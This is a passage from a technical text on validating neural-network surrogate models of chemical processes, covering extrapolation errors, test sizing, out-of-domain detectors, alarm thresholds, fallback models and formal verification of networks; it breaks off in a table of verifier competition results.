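Two studies from 2026 tested surrogates on inputs beyond their training ranges. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors*, Fernández-García, Modestino and Maldonado (2026) modelled a channel in which a dissolved chemical reacts at an electrode. They trained a PINN on the governing equations alone, with no simulated data. Across 1,000 random conditions inside the training ranges, its mean relative error against a conventional solver was about 1%.

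They then raised one input at a time above its training maximum, in steps, and drew the others from their normal ranges. At the furthest step, the values exceeded the maximum by up to twice the width of the training range. The mean error grew as follows.

| Input raised above its range | Mean error, compared with inside the range |
|---|---|
| Overpotential (the extra voltage that drives the reaction) | 27.7 times |
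| Flow velocity | 2.3 times |
| Diffusivity | 2.3 times |
| Inlet concentration | 1.3 times |
| Temperature | 1.2 times |

Fernández-García and colleagues conclude that the surrogate "remains robust" under controlled extrapolation, with overpotential as the most challenging input. But extrapolating overpotential raised the mean error from about 1% to more than 25%, which is too large for most uses. The reaction rate depends exponentially on overpotential, so at 300 K, going from the training maximum of 0.3 V to 0.9 V multiplies the exponential term by about 100,000.

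The good result for temperature does not mean that surrogates extrapolate safely in temperature. In the study's equations, temperature affects the reaction only through the ratio of overpotential to temperature. Raising the temperature lowers this ratio, which keeps it inside the range the network had already learned. The study did not test lower temperatures, which would raise the ratio. In the cooled reactor, by contrast, higher temperatures are the dangerous ones.

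The same study shows that a random test can miss larger errors inside the training ranges. When all five inputs were within 10% of one of their limits, the mean error was 3.15 times the usual figure. A random condition has about one chance in 3,125 of being this close to the limits on all five inputs, so a random test of 1,000 conditions would probably include none. All these figures are means over many conditions, and the study does not report a worst case.

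The methyl acetate study tested its surrogates on 345 simulations in which one or more inputs were at least 20% outside their ranges. The best network had these scores.

| | Yield, inside the ranges | Yield, outside | Energy cost, inside | Energy cost, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Mean percentage error | 1.3% | 7.0% | 2.4% | 11.3% |

The researchers conclude that this network has "low sensitivity" to the change of conditions. R² supports this, but the percentage errors are about five times as large outside the ranges as inside. The other 11 models did worse, with mean errors for yield of 15% to 115% outside the ranges. The researchers also used the out-of-range results to help choose the network. The best of 12 models on one test will tend to score better on that test than on a new one, so an unbiased error figure would need further data.

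They then used an optimizer to search the surrogate for settings with high yield and low energy cost, and ran the simulator at the settings it found. They write that the predicted energy cost was within 10% of the simulator's, but in their table the error exceeds 10% at 18 of the 29 settings. It averages about 19%, eight times the average inside the training ranges. Four of the 29 settings serve as examples, with costs in euros per kilogram.

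| Yield in the simulator | Cost predicted by the surrogate | Cost in the simulator | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.1% | 0.0064 | 0.0080 | −20% |
| 93.1% | 0.0080 | 0.0088 | −9% |
| 94.1% | 0.0093 | 0.0089 | +4% |
| 95.0% | 0.0190 | 0.0094 | +102% |

The study reports no systematic bias, but the surrogate's predictions are too low at one end of the range and too high at the other. This undermines one of the main findings, that the last few points of yield require disproportionately more energy. Between 91% and 95% yield, the surrogate's predicted energy use triples, while the simulator's rises by less than a fifth. All of these settings are within the training ranges, but many combine the longest reactor with the highest temperature allowed, a corner where training data are sparse.

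A longer table of 150 settings contains one for which the simulator gives an energy cost five times the surrogate's and a yield eight percentage points lower. Very similar settings show nothing unusual, so the simulator may have failed at that setting, or the entry may be a misprint. The study does not discuss the discrepancy. If it had reported the worst case, someone would have had to find out whether the surrogate or the simulator was wrong.

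### How much a clean test proves

Engineers can turn a test into a statement about risk if they first set a tolerance, say 1 K, and count every larger error as a failure. Suppose that the surrogate fails in a fraction $p$ of cases. The chance that $n$ independent random cases all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 99% confidence that $p$ is below 0.1%, the test must be long enough that a surrogate with $p = 0.001$ would pass it at most 1% of the time:

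$$(1-0.001)^n \le 0.01 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999} \approx 4602.9 .$$

So 4,603 cases without a failure are enough. In general, the number needed is about $4.6/p$, so a limit of one in 10,000 requires about 46,000 cases. If one case fails, the engineers can't discard it. To reach the same conclusion while allowing one failure, they would have had to plan for about 6,600 cases. They also can't retrain the surrogate on its failures and repeat the test with the same cases, because the model would no longer be independent of them.

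The cases must also be independent. Plant data recorded every minute reach 4,603 entries in just over three days, but those entries might describe only a few different situations. The 13,494 distillation cases come from 420 mixtures. If the surrogate tends to be right or wrong about a whole mixture, the test provides much less evidence than 13,494 independent cases would. With 420 independent cases, a test with no failures would put an upper bound of about 1.1% on the failure rate.

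The weakest assumption is that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases. Suppose one test case in 2,000 is an upset, and the surrogate fails in every upset but never otherwise. Its failure rate is 0.05%, so the claim of "below 0.1%" is true. It also has about a 10% chance of passing all 4,603 test cases, because the sample may contain no upsets. But if half of the exercises on a training simulator are upsets, it fails in half of them.

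If no kind of case is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the test, then

$$p_{\text{use}} \le k\,p_{\text{test}} .$$

In the example, upsets are 1,000 times as common in operator training as in the test, so a limit of 0.1% becomes a useless 100%. In control, $k$ is hard to know in advance, because the controller's moves determine which conditions come next, and an optimizer steers the process toward unusual ones. Sampling evenly over the input ranges doesn't solve the problem, because no plant's operating time is spread evenly across them.

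A better approach is to test each region separately, with its own sample and its own limit. Ten regions at 4,603 cases each would take 46,030 simulator runs. With a simulator like the refinery's, which takes one to ten seconds a run, the computing would take between 13 hours and about five days if every run converges. Each limit then holds regardless of how often its region occurs in use, as long as the cases tested in the region are typical of those that occur there in use. The limits still apply only to the surrogate's disagreement with the simulator, not with the plant.

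## Detecting when a model is outside its training data

The error limits from a test apply only to inputs that resemble the test cases, so an out-of-domain detector has to check each new input while the surrogate is in use. The detector computes a score from the input and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold, which suggests that the input lies outside the validity domain. This domain is the region where there is evidence that the surrogate is accurate enough. Most detectors estimate it from the training inputs alone.

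### Ranges and correlations

The simplest detector is a range check, which stores the lowest and highest training value of each input and accepts a reading if every value lies within its limits. This works when simulations have covered the whole region within those limits, but plant records rarely cover it. Kramer, Leonard and Ungar, in *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, point out that separate limits treat the inputs as if they varied independently. If the inputs are correlated, much of the region within the limits contains no training data.

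Suppose the cooled reactor's coolant valve opens as the tank warms, so tank temperature and coolant flow have a correlation of 0.95 in the records. If both are standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a reading of (1.5, −1.5) means a fairly hot tank with a fairly low coolant flow. Each value is well inside a range of −3 to 3, but together they suggest that the cooling is failing.

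Hotelling's $T^2$ takes the correlation into account. For standardized readings $x$ with correlation matrix $S$, it is $T^2 = x^{T}S^{-1}x$, which for two variables with correlation $r$ becomes

$$T^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2r\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{1-r^2} = \frac{2.25 + 4.275 + 2.25}{0.0975} = 90 .$$

If the data follow a bell curve, 99% of normal readings score below 9.2. The reading (1.5, 1.5), a hot tank with a high coolant flow, scores only 2.3. $T^2$ accepts readings inside an ellipse with about a quarter of the area of the square that the range check accepts.

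With dozens of correlated sensors, $S$ is nearly impossible to invert reliably. Engineers therefore use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They keep the main directions, compute $T^2$ along those, and measure what is left over with the squared prediction error (SPE). *Quantum Annealing for Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives the formula, in which the columns of $P$ are the retained directions:

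$$\text{SPE} = \lVert x - PP^{T}x \rVert^2 .$$

In the example, the direction in which both variables rise together accounts for 97.5% of the variance. If the engineer keeps only that direction, the two statistics respond to different readings.

| Reading | $T^2$ (99% limit 6.6) | SPE (99% limit 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.3 | 0 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 0 | 4.5 |
| (4, 4) | 16.4 | 0 |

The reading from the cooling failure now has a $T^2$ of zero, so only the SPE detects it. A monitor needs both statistics, and each takes just a few matrix multiplications to compute.

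PCA monitoring describes normal operation as a single ellipse in a flat subspace. If the data lie on a curved surface, the ellipse must be large enough to enclose that surface, so faults that fall inside the ellipse but off the surface can go undetected. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) reports such a failure on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark since 1993. PCA monitoring missed every simulated fault, whereas methods that allow for curvature detected at least some. The test was unusually hard because ten copies of the plant ran together and each fault affected only one of them.

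### The convex hull and the problem of many dimensions

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. With two inputs, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. An input $x$ lies inside if it is a weighted average of training points:

$$x = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

A linear program can test whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data. An optimizer needs the hull's flat faces as constraints, and the number of faces grows steeply with the number of inputs. Courrieu proposed the hull as a network's domain of validity in 1994, and process engineers later built it into optimization, according to *Obey validity limits of data-driven models through topological data analysis* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2021). The hull follows correlations between inputs better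 than a box set by each input's minimum and maximum, but it includes any gap between two clusters and the empty space inside a bend in the data. A single bad record can also stretch it.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They define extrapolation as prediction outside the hull and argue that, with more than about 100 dimensions, practically every new point is outside. Their main theorem is that, for points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, as $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of $N$ earlier points unless $N$ exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. They also tested the internal features that a trained image network computes from photographs. With a million training images, 90% of new images fell inside the hull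 for ten features, 26% for 20 and 1% for 30. Since such networks classify new images well, they conclude that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of accuracy.

A hull detector is therefore likely to raise constant alarms on a plant with a hundred sensors, though it can work for a surrogate with a handful of effective inputs. Plant data are usually said to have few effective dimensions, because mass balances tie flows together and controllers hold many variables nearly still. But this helps only if the data lie in a flat subspace. In one of the experiments by Balestriero and colleagues, the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, and adding further dimensions around it made no difference. Data along a single curved line, however, gained nothing from being one-dimensional. The Tennessee Eastman data seem to fall between these cases, since the manifold-fitting study reduced them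 to 22 dimensions and judged that they probably lie on a curved surface. If plant data behave at all like the image features, 22 dimensions are already too many for a hull. Even with a handful of effective inputs, someone must also check the SPE, because a fault can push the plant out of the subspace without moving its projection out of the hull.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied by allowing for curvature. He compressed the features of image classifiers with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. Eight dimensions, and sometimes four, preserved the classifiers' accuracy, and in those dimensions nearly all test images fell inside the hull. However, closeness to training points predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. Both sides therefore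 agree that the hull is a poor guide to accuracy, though they disagree about what to call interpolation.

### Local data density

Process engineers had reached a similar view thirty years earlier. In 1992, Leonard, Kramer and Ungar published a network that computes its own reliability, and their patent explains the design. They define extrapolation as prediction in any region with too little training data, including a hole in the middle. Their network consists of units that each respond to inputs near a centre $x_h$. The response $a_h$ is close to 1 at the centre and fades to 0 with distance. After training, each unit also stores a local density $\rho_h = n_h/(K V_h)$, where $n_h$ is the number of training points near the unit, $K$ the total number and $V_h$ the volume the unit covers. The density at a new input is

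$$\rho(x) = \frac{\sum_h a_h(x)\,\rho_h}{\sum_h a_h(x) + 1 - \max_h a_h(x)} .$$

Far from all the data, every response is near zero, so the numerator approaches 0, the denominator approaches 1, and the density falls to zero. Without the two extra terms, the formula would return the density of the nearest unit, however far away it was.

In a test with one input, Kramer and colleagues trained the network on points between −1 and 1 and set the threshold at the lowest density of any training point. The network then signalled extrapolation below −1.1 and above 0.99. They also modelled a simulated chemical reactor from 114 examples, with feed temperatures between 370 and 430 K. The network also gives each prediction an error bar, based on its errors on nearby data during cross-validation. Far from the data, the error bar settles at the value of the nearest unit, so it can be narrow even where no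 data support the prediction. A user therefore has to check the density first and use the error bar only if the density is high enough.

A simpler density estimate needs no special network. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) gives it as $\rho = (k-1)/(MV)$, where $V$ is the volume of the neighbourhood containing the $k$ nearest of $M$ training points. Such densities correlate with the errors of models that predict the energies of atoms. The method requires storing the training data and searching them for every prediction. Choosing how to measure distance is harder. Near the reactor's threshold, a change of 1 K in the coolant can matter more than a change of 10 K elsewhere, but an ordinary distance gives every standardized unit the same weight.

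### Learning a boundary and keeping an optimizer inside it

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around the training points without estimating the density everywhere. It accepts an input if

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x_i - x\rVert^2} - \rho \;\ge\; 0 .$$

Each training point $x_i$ contributes a bump, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $\rho$. Most weights are zero, so only the points on or outside the boundary, called support vectors, affect the result. The setting $\nu$ caps the share of training points that may fall outside, so the boundary can exclude bad records. A larger $\gamma$ makes the bumps narrower, and if it is too large, the boundary wraps around individual points. If it is too small, the boundary also encloses gaps in the data. There are usually no examples of invalid inputs to tune $\gamma$ against, so choosing it takes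 judgment.

Schweidtmann and colleagues used this boundary to keep optimizers from drifting toward points where the surrogate is wrong. They first examine the shape of the training data with a method called persistent homology, which links all points closer together than some distance and then slowly increases that distance. As it grows, single points join into clusters, chains of links close into rings around empty areas, and eventually the rings fill in. A cluster or hole that lasts over a wide range of distances is probably a real feature of the data, while one that disappears quickly is probably noise. If the analysis finds holes or separate clusters, they train a one-class SVM to define the boundary. Otherwise they use the convex hull. An optimizer then searches for the best operating point inside the chosen boundary.

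They tested both boundaries on eight noisy two-dimensional data sets. For each, they trained a small network to imitate a known function with several peaks and valleys, then used an optimizer to find the point where the network's prediction was lowest. The table gives the network's error at that point.

| Shape of the data | Error with the convex hull | Error with the one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|
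| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the banana-shaped data, the optimizer chose a point on the concave side, where the network predicted −5.2 but the true value was about +3.3. The SVM gave much smaller errors in five cases and about the same in the other three. For the box with a hole, the SVM still allowed an error of 0.70 and led the optimizer away from the best valid point.

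The selection rule also has a flaw. Persistent homology detects holes and clusters but not dents, and Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge that its diagrams for the banana and the plain box look much like those for the oval. Their rule would therefore select the convex hull for both the banana and the box, with errors of 8.52 and 2.14. It would be safer to use the one-class SVM by default and use the topological analysis to learn about the data.

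Solving with the SVM as a constraint takes longer than with the hull, but not prohibitively long. In the usual formulation, the solver took between 140 seconds and its limit of 1,000 seconds. Rewriting the constraint so that the solver searched only over the original inputs cut the time to less than a second in all eight cases.

Schweidtmann and colleagues' industrial example is a sulphur recovery unit in Priolo, Italy, which turns hydrogen sulphide from refinery gas into sulphur. About 10,000 plant records were available. Two networks predict the hydrogen sulphide and sulphur dioxide left in the tail gas from five flows, each at four points in time. The topological analysis of these 20 inputs found several lasting holes and a separate cluster, so they used the SVM. In a third of a second, the optimizer found a secondary air flow that the networks predicted would bring the two gases almost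 exactly into the right proportion. This flow was 0.266 in the data's scaled units, above the recent values of 0.17 to 0.20. They had no physical model of the unit, so they could not check what the larger flow would have done.

### Models that estimate their own uncertainty

A Gaussian process predicts an output from the training outputs, with more weight on nearby points, and gives a variance with each prediction. A kernel $k$ measures how similar two inputs are, for example $k(x,x') = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2}$. The variance at a new input $x_*$ is

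$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^{T}(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_* ,$$

where $K$ holds the similarities among training points, $k_*$ their similarities to $x_*$, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise in the data. Near the data, the second term almost cancels the first. Far away it vanishes, and the variance reaches its maximum. *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization* (2026) calls such models "distance-aware" and contrasts them with deep networks, which lack this property.

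The training outputs affect the formula only through the length scale $\ell$, which the fitting procedure sets. If the reactor data stop at 360 K, where the rate still changes slowly with temperature, the fit may produce a long $\ell$ and underestimate the uncertainty at 380 K. The method can also need too much memory. $K$ has one row and one column for each training case, so the million cases behind the distillation surrogate of Bubel and colleagues would need a matrix of a trillion entries, or about eight terabytes. Engineers can use approximations, or fit a Gaussian process to a small subset of the cases and use it only to detect unfamiliar inputs.

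An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starts or on different resamplings of the data. The spread of their predictions serves as the score. Paass used resampling in *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm* to estimate how uncertain a network's prediction is for an unseen input. Ten networks take ten times as much computation to train and run as one, which is usually acceptable for a surrogate. A wide spread is a good reason to distrust a prediction, but networks of the same type trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so close agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy. For example, if ten ReLU networks learn the reactor's rate curve up to 360 K and continue at similar slopes, they could all underpredict the rate at 380 K by about a third.

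Conformal prediction puts a calibrated interval around the output of any model. The engineer sets aside some cases, computes the surrogate's absolute error on each and sorts the errors. With 999 cases, the 990th smallest error becomes the half-width of the interval, which will contain the true value in at least 99% of new cases if they come from the same distribution as the 999. The method takes very little computation, and *High Performance, Low Reliability* (2026) uses it to compare the uncertainty of models across 112 tabular data sets. The basic version can't detect when a model is outside its training data, because its interval has the same width everywhere. If the half-width is 0.3 K and the surrogate predicts 324 K when the reactor is running away to 378 K, the interval still runs from 323.7 to 324.3 K.

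### How detectors perform in comparisons

Most evidence on process data comes from fault detection, where a detector learns from normal operation and must flag faults. A fault is one way a plant can move outside the detector's training data. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process. The detectors were a three-standard-deviation range check on each sensor, a form of PCA, an autoencoder, a set of linear models that each predict one variable from all the others, and an LSTM (a network that learns patterns over time). The table gives the percentage of samples each detector classified correctly for five of the faults.

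| Fault | Range check | PCA | Autoencoder | Linear models | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling water temperature (fault 4) | 87.1 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| Condenser cooling water temperature (fault 5) | 41.0 | 16.4 | 65.7 | 99.7 | 28.6 |
| Feed temperature (fault 10) | 49.3 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 66.1 | 20.7 |
| Reaction kinetics (fault 13) | 82.5 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| Unknown (fault 19) | 42.3 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 69.4 | 22.8 |

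The linear models did best overall but scored below 80% on five of the 17 faults in the full results. These scores combine missed faults and false alarms, which makes them hard to interpret. In the benchmark's usual test runs, the fault begins after 160 of 960 samples. If the same holds here, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 16.7%, and one that always did would score 83.3%. PCA would then have done no better on the condenser fault than a detector that never raised an alarm. The range check beat PCA on all 17 faults, but it may have done so by raising too many alarms. With 53 independent sensors and limits at three standard deviations, about 13% of normal samples would have at least one value out of range.

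Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, avoided this ambiguity by fixing the false-alarm rate. A detector that checks the plant every 30 seconds runs 2,880 times a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. Blakely ran 11 detectors at the 0.1% rate on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on records from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, adding the same kinds of artificial disturbance to both. The disturbances imitate cyberattacks and stay within each sensor's normal limits. The table gives the share of disturbed samples missed by the best classical detector (such as $T^2$ or PCA) and by the better of two neural ones.

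| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Unstable control loop | 0% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Oscillating flow | 0% | 94% | 66% | 99% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the real plant, the best classical detector caught seven of nine disturbances completely, while the neural detectors never caught more than 12% of the disturbed samples. A plain limit alarm gave no false alarms but detected almost nothing until the disturbances became extreme. The results favour classical methods for a plant in steady operation. The sodium loop's records contain no start-ups or shutdowns, where Blakely expects neural detectors to do better. He also set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, so the real false-alarm rates could be higher.

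Other studies also found that detectors did worse on real equipment than on the simulator. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (2023) compared 27 deep-learning detectors on the simulated plant. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) reports that the same methods gave "only very poor results" on a real batch distillation plant, and describes the simulated data as much better behaved. Blakely reports that a 2026 benchmark of 30 methods by Hartung and colleagues found much lower scores on two pilot plants than those commonly published for the simulator. An engineer should therefore measure a detector's missed and false alarms on the plant where it will run.

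These studies tested detectors that monitor a plant. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested detectors attached to prediction models, which is closer to a surrogate's situation. The models predict properties of materials, such as stiffness, from crystal structure. In each of 264 settings, the researchers left one kind of material, such as nitrides, out of training and tested how well 15 detectors could distinguish it from the familiar kinds. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates an unfamiliar material as stranger than a familiar one. The best detector averaged 0.531, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

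The detectors in this benchmark used the network's internal features, not its inputs. To find out whether the features held any useful information, Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on them with labels showing which materials were unfamiliar. For two of the five properties, the classifiers did somewhat better than the detectors, so the features held information that the detectors didn't use. For the other three, the classifiers did no better than chance. The networks had discarded whatever distinguished the new materials because their predictions didn't depend on it. A process surrogate usually has few enough inputs for a detector to check them directly, and this result is a good reason to do so.

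### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A model can be accurate on unfamiliar inputs. In 111 of the 264 settings, Yu and colleagues' models were at least as accurate on the unfamiliar materials as on the familiar ones. Where the models got worse, the best detector worked better the more the error grew, although the growth in error explained less than half of the variation in the detector's scores. A detector that flags every unfamiliar input will therefore reject many good predictions.

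The opposite error, accepting inputs for which the surrogate is wrong, is more dangerous. Suppose a plant replaces its catalyst with a less active one. Feed, temperature and pressure stay within their usual ranges and combinations, so every input detector accepts them, but the surrogate now predicts too much conversion. Similarly, with the fouled reactor jacket, the surrogate's inputs look normal but its prediction is about 57 K too low. Blakely's replay disturbance is an extreme case, because the readings are real records of normal operation, and no detector flagged them.

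Finding such changes requires comparing predicted and measured outputs, and one reading may not be enough. If the normal differences have a standard deviation of 1 K, a persistent shift of 0.5 K cannot be distinguished from noise in one reading, but the average of 100 independent readings has a standard error of 0.1 K, which is small enough to reveal it. The detectors in the Tennessee Eastman comparison could find the drift in reaction kinetics, probably because they monitored all the plant's measurements, including those that respond to the reaction, and not just the inputs of a model. Pomerleau (1992), in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, scored a driving network by how well it could reconstruct its own input, but a check of that kind would miss the new catalyst because the inputs have not changed.

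Some outputs take hours to measure, so plants often use learned models called soft sensors to estimate qualities such as concentration between laboratory samples. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that these estimates drift after feedstock changes or maintenance, and that collecting new samples, analysing them and retraining the model can take hours or days. Meanwhile, the biased estimates can affect control and alarms. The paper proposes having a language model read shift logs and maintenance records to judge whether a sensor has become biased or the process itself has changed. A log entry such as "catalyst replaced" can reveal a problem before any measurement does. A training simulator has no live plant to compare with, so engineers have to look for changes in the plant's records and update the model.

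Even a correct alarm does not show what caused it. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026) points out that a failure and a legitimate change of production can alter the data in the same way, so a planned change may set off many false alarms. The Tennessee Eastman process has six operating modes, and *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that a detector trained in one mode may not work in another. For a surrogate, however, an alarm after a planned change of mode may be correct even though the plant is healthy, because the model has no training data for the new mode.

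### Setting the threshold

Ammar Khodja and colleagues set their thresholds at the mean score on normal data plus three standard deviations, which they associate with 99.73% confidence. That figure is correct for a bell curve with limits three standard deviations above and below the mean, but detector scores are often squared errors, which have a long upper tail. If the error in one variable follows a bell curve, its square exceeds the mean plus three standard deviations 2.2% of the time. With a decision every 30 seconds, that is about 63 false alarms a day.

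It is safer to set the threshold for flagging an input by counting how many known cases would exceed it. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) removes each training point in turn, measures its distance to the nearest remaining points and uses a chosen percentile of these distances as the threshold. The same approach works for any score, and a separate set of normal cases gives a fairer result than the training data. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 cases, because with fewer, no score is rare enough to serve as the limit. These cases must be independent, as in a test of accuracy.

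The right false-alarm rate also depends on how often the surrogate leaves its domain. Suppose this happens in one sample in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of these samples with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only about 8% of its alarms will be real, and operators will soon learn to ignore them. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises the share to 47% if the detector still catches 90%, but with a higher threshold it will usually miss more. Frequent false alarms do little harm if an alarm only switches to a slower model, but they are expensive and create risks of their own if it shuts down the plant. An engineer should therefore decide what will follow an alarm before choosing the threshold.

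### What follows an alarm

Equinor's *Machine Learning Integration*, part of the Norwegian energy company's documentation for its process simulator NeqSim, describes a program that uses a physics model as a backup for its surrogates. The program stores each surrogate with the minimum and maximum of every input in its training data. It runs the surrogate only if a new input is within these limits. If the input is outside them, or if the surrogate fails, it uses the physics model instead. The program also records how often each surrogate fails or receives inputs outside its limits. Engineers could take a rising rate as a sign that the plant has moved away from the training data and that the surrogate needs retraining.

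A second component checks actions that an AI system proposes. It rejects impossible values, such as a valve more than fully open, and values beyond the limits set for the equipment. It can also check the mass and energy balances, with tolerances of 1% for mass and 5% for energy in the documentation's example. When it rejects an action, it lists the reasons, and the program can substitute a safe default.

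This structure is sound, but the checks are basic. The input test is a range check, so it would accept the hot tank with low coolant flow, for which $T^2$ is 90. The balance test would accept any wrong answer that conserves mass and energy. An engineer could keep the structure and replace the range check with a stronger detector.

The physics model also has to be fast enough and to converge in the unusual conditions that set off the alarm. The Italian refinery's simulator can take ten seconds, during which a temperature deviation near the reactor's unstable balance point grows by about 60%. A predictive controller may therefore need a fallback that requires no model, such as handing over to basic control with conservative set points. Holding the last settings is simpler, but it would not stop a runaway that had already begun.

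When the model leaves its validity domain, a training simulator can pause the exercise or alert the instructor, in line with the stated limits on the simulator's use. Aviation engineers define such limits in advance as an operational design domain. Switching models in the middle of an exercise is risky because the two models will disagree slightly, and the displayed temperature may jump for no physical reason. If the input hovers near the threshold, the program may switch back and forth. A common remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the surrogate resumes only when the input is well inside its domain.

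A fallback can have the same error as the surrogate. If the simulator also assumes a clean jacket, switching to it will not correct the error, and protection depends on equipment that responds to the measured temperature, such as an independent high-temperature trip.

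## Mathematical proof and probabilistic guarantees

A trained network is a fixed formula, so engineers can prove that it has a given property for every input in a stated region, including rare inputs that random tests would miss. Random tests can only put an upper bound on how often the surrogate fails. A proof might establish that the predicted reactor temperature stays at or below 400 K for every coolant temperature between 290 and 305 K, or that the prediction stays within 1 K of a reference model throughout that range.

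Programs called verifiers search for such proofs. A verifier takes the network, the region and the property, then proves the property, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or runs out of time. A counterexample gives engineers a specific operating condition in which the surrogate is wrong.

### How verifiers bound a network's output

Consider a network with two ReLU units and inputs $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1:

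$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

The simplest way to find an upper limit for $y$ is to pass ranges through the network one layer at a time. The difference $a-b$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so $y$ is at most 2. This interval bound is valid but twice the true maximum, because it does not account for the fact that the two units can't both be positive: the first requires $a$ to exceed $b$, and the second requires the opposite. In a deep network the overestimate grows from layer to layer, and the bounds soon become too wide to use.

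Linear relaxation keeps some of the connection by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. If a unit's input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the first unit is at most $(a-b+1)/2$ and the second at most $(b-a+1)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels $a$ and $b$ and gives $y \le 1$, which is the true maximum, reached at $a=1$, $b=0$. The method is seldom this exact. Even here, the straight lines allow $y=1$ when $a=b$, where its true value is 0, and such gaps accumulate in larger networks.

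Splitting the problem into cases closes the gaps. If $a \ge b$, the second unit is off and $y = a-b$, which is at most 1. If $b \ge a$, the first unit is off and $y = b-a$, which is also at most 1, so the maximum is 1. But 50 units that could each be on or off would give about $10^{15}$ cases. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, computing a linear bound for each case and splitting the case further only if the bound is too loose to settle the property. A unit whose input has the same sign throughout the region needs no splitting, so small regions are usually easier to verify.

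Mixed-integer programming gives the same search to a general-purpose optimizer. Each unit's output $h$ gets a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1, with four linear constraints:

$$h \ge 0,\qquad h \ge z,\qquad h \le u\,\delta,\qquad h \le z - l\,(1-\delta).$$

The constraints force $h=z$ when $\delta=1$ and $h=0$ when $\delta=0$. The optimizer can then find the exact maximum of any output. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) instead use logic to search for an input that breaks the property. They try combinations of on and off settings for the units and check each one with linear arithmetic. When a combination is impossible, they add a rule that excludes others like it. If every combination is impossible, the property holds.

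The mixed-integer form also lets engineers find a surrogate's optimum and prove that it is global. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) applies it to a surrogate of a plant that makes hydrogen from natural gas. The optimizer chooses the gas-to-steam ratio and how much gas bypasses the reformer, and proves that no other choice gives a higher predicted hydrogen content. The proof covers only the surrogate's prediction, so the real plant may do worse than predicted.

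### What current verifiers can handle

Developers of verifiers compete every year on common problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table compares α,β-CROWN with PyRAT, which came third, on five sets of problems.

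| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% | 83% |
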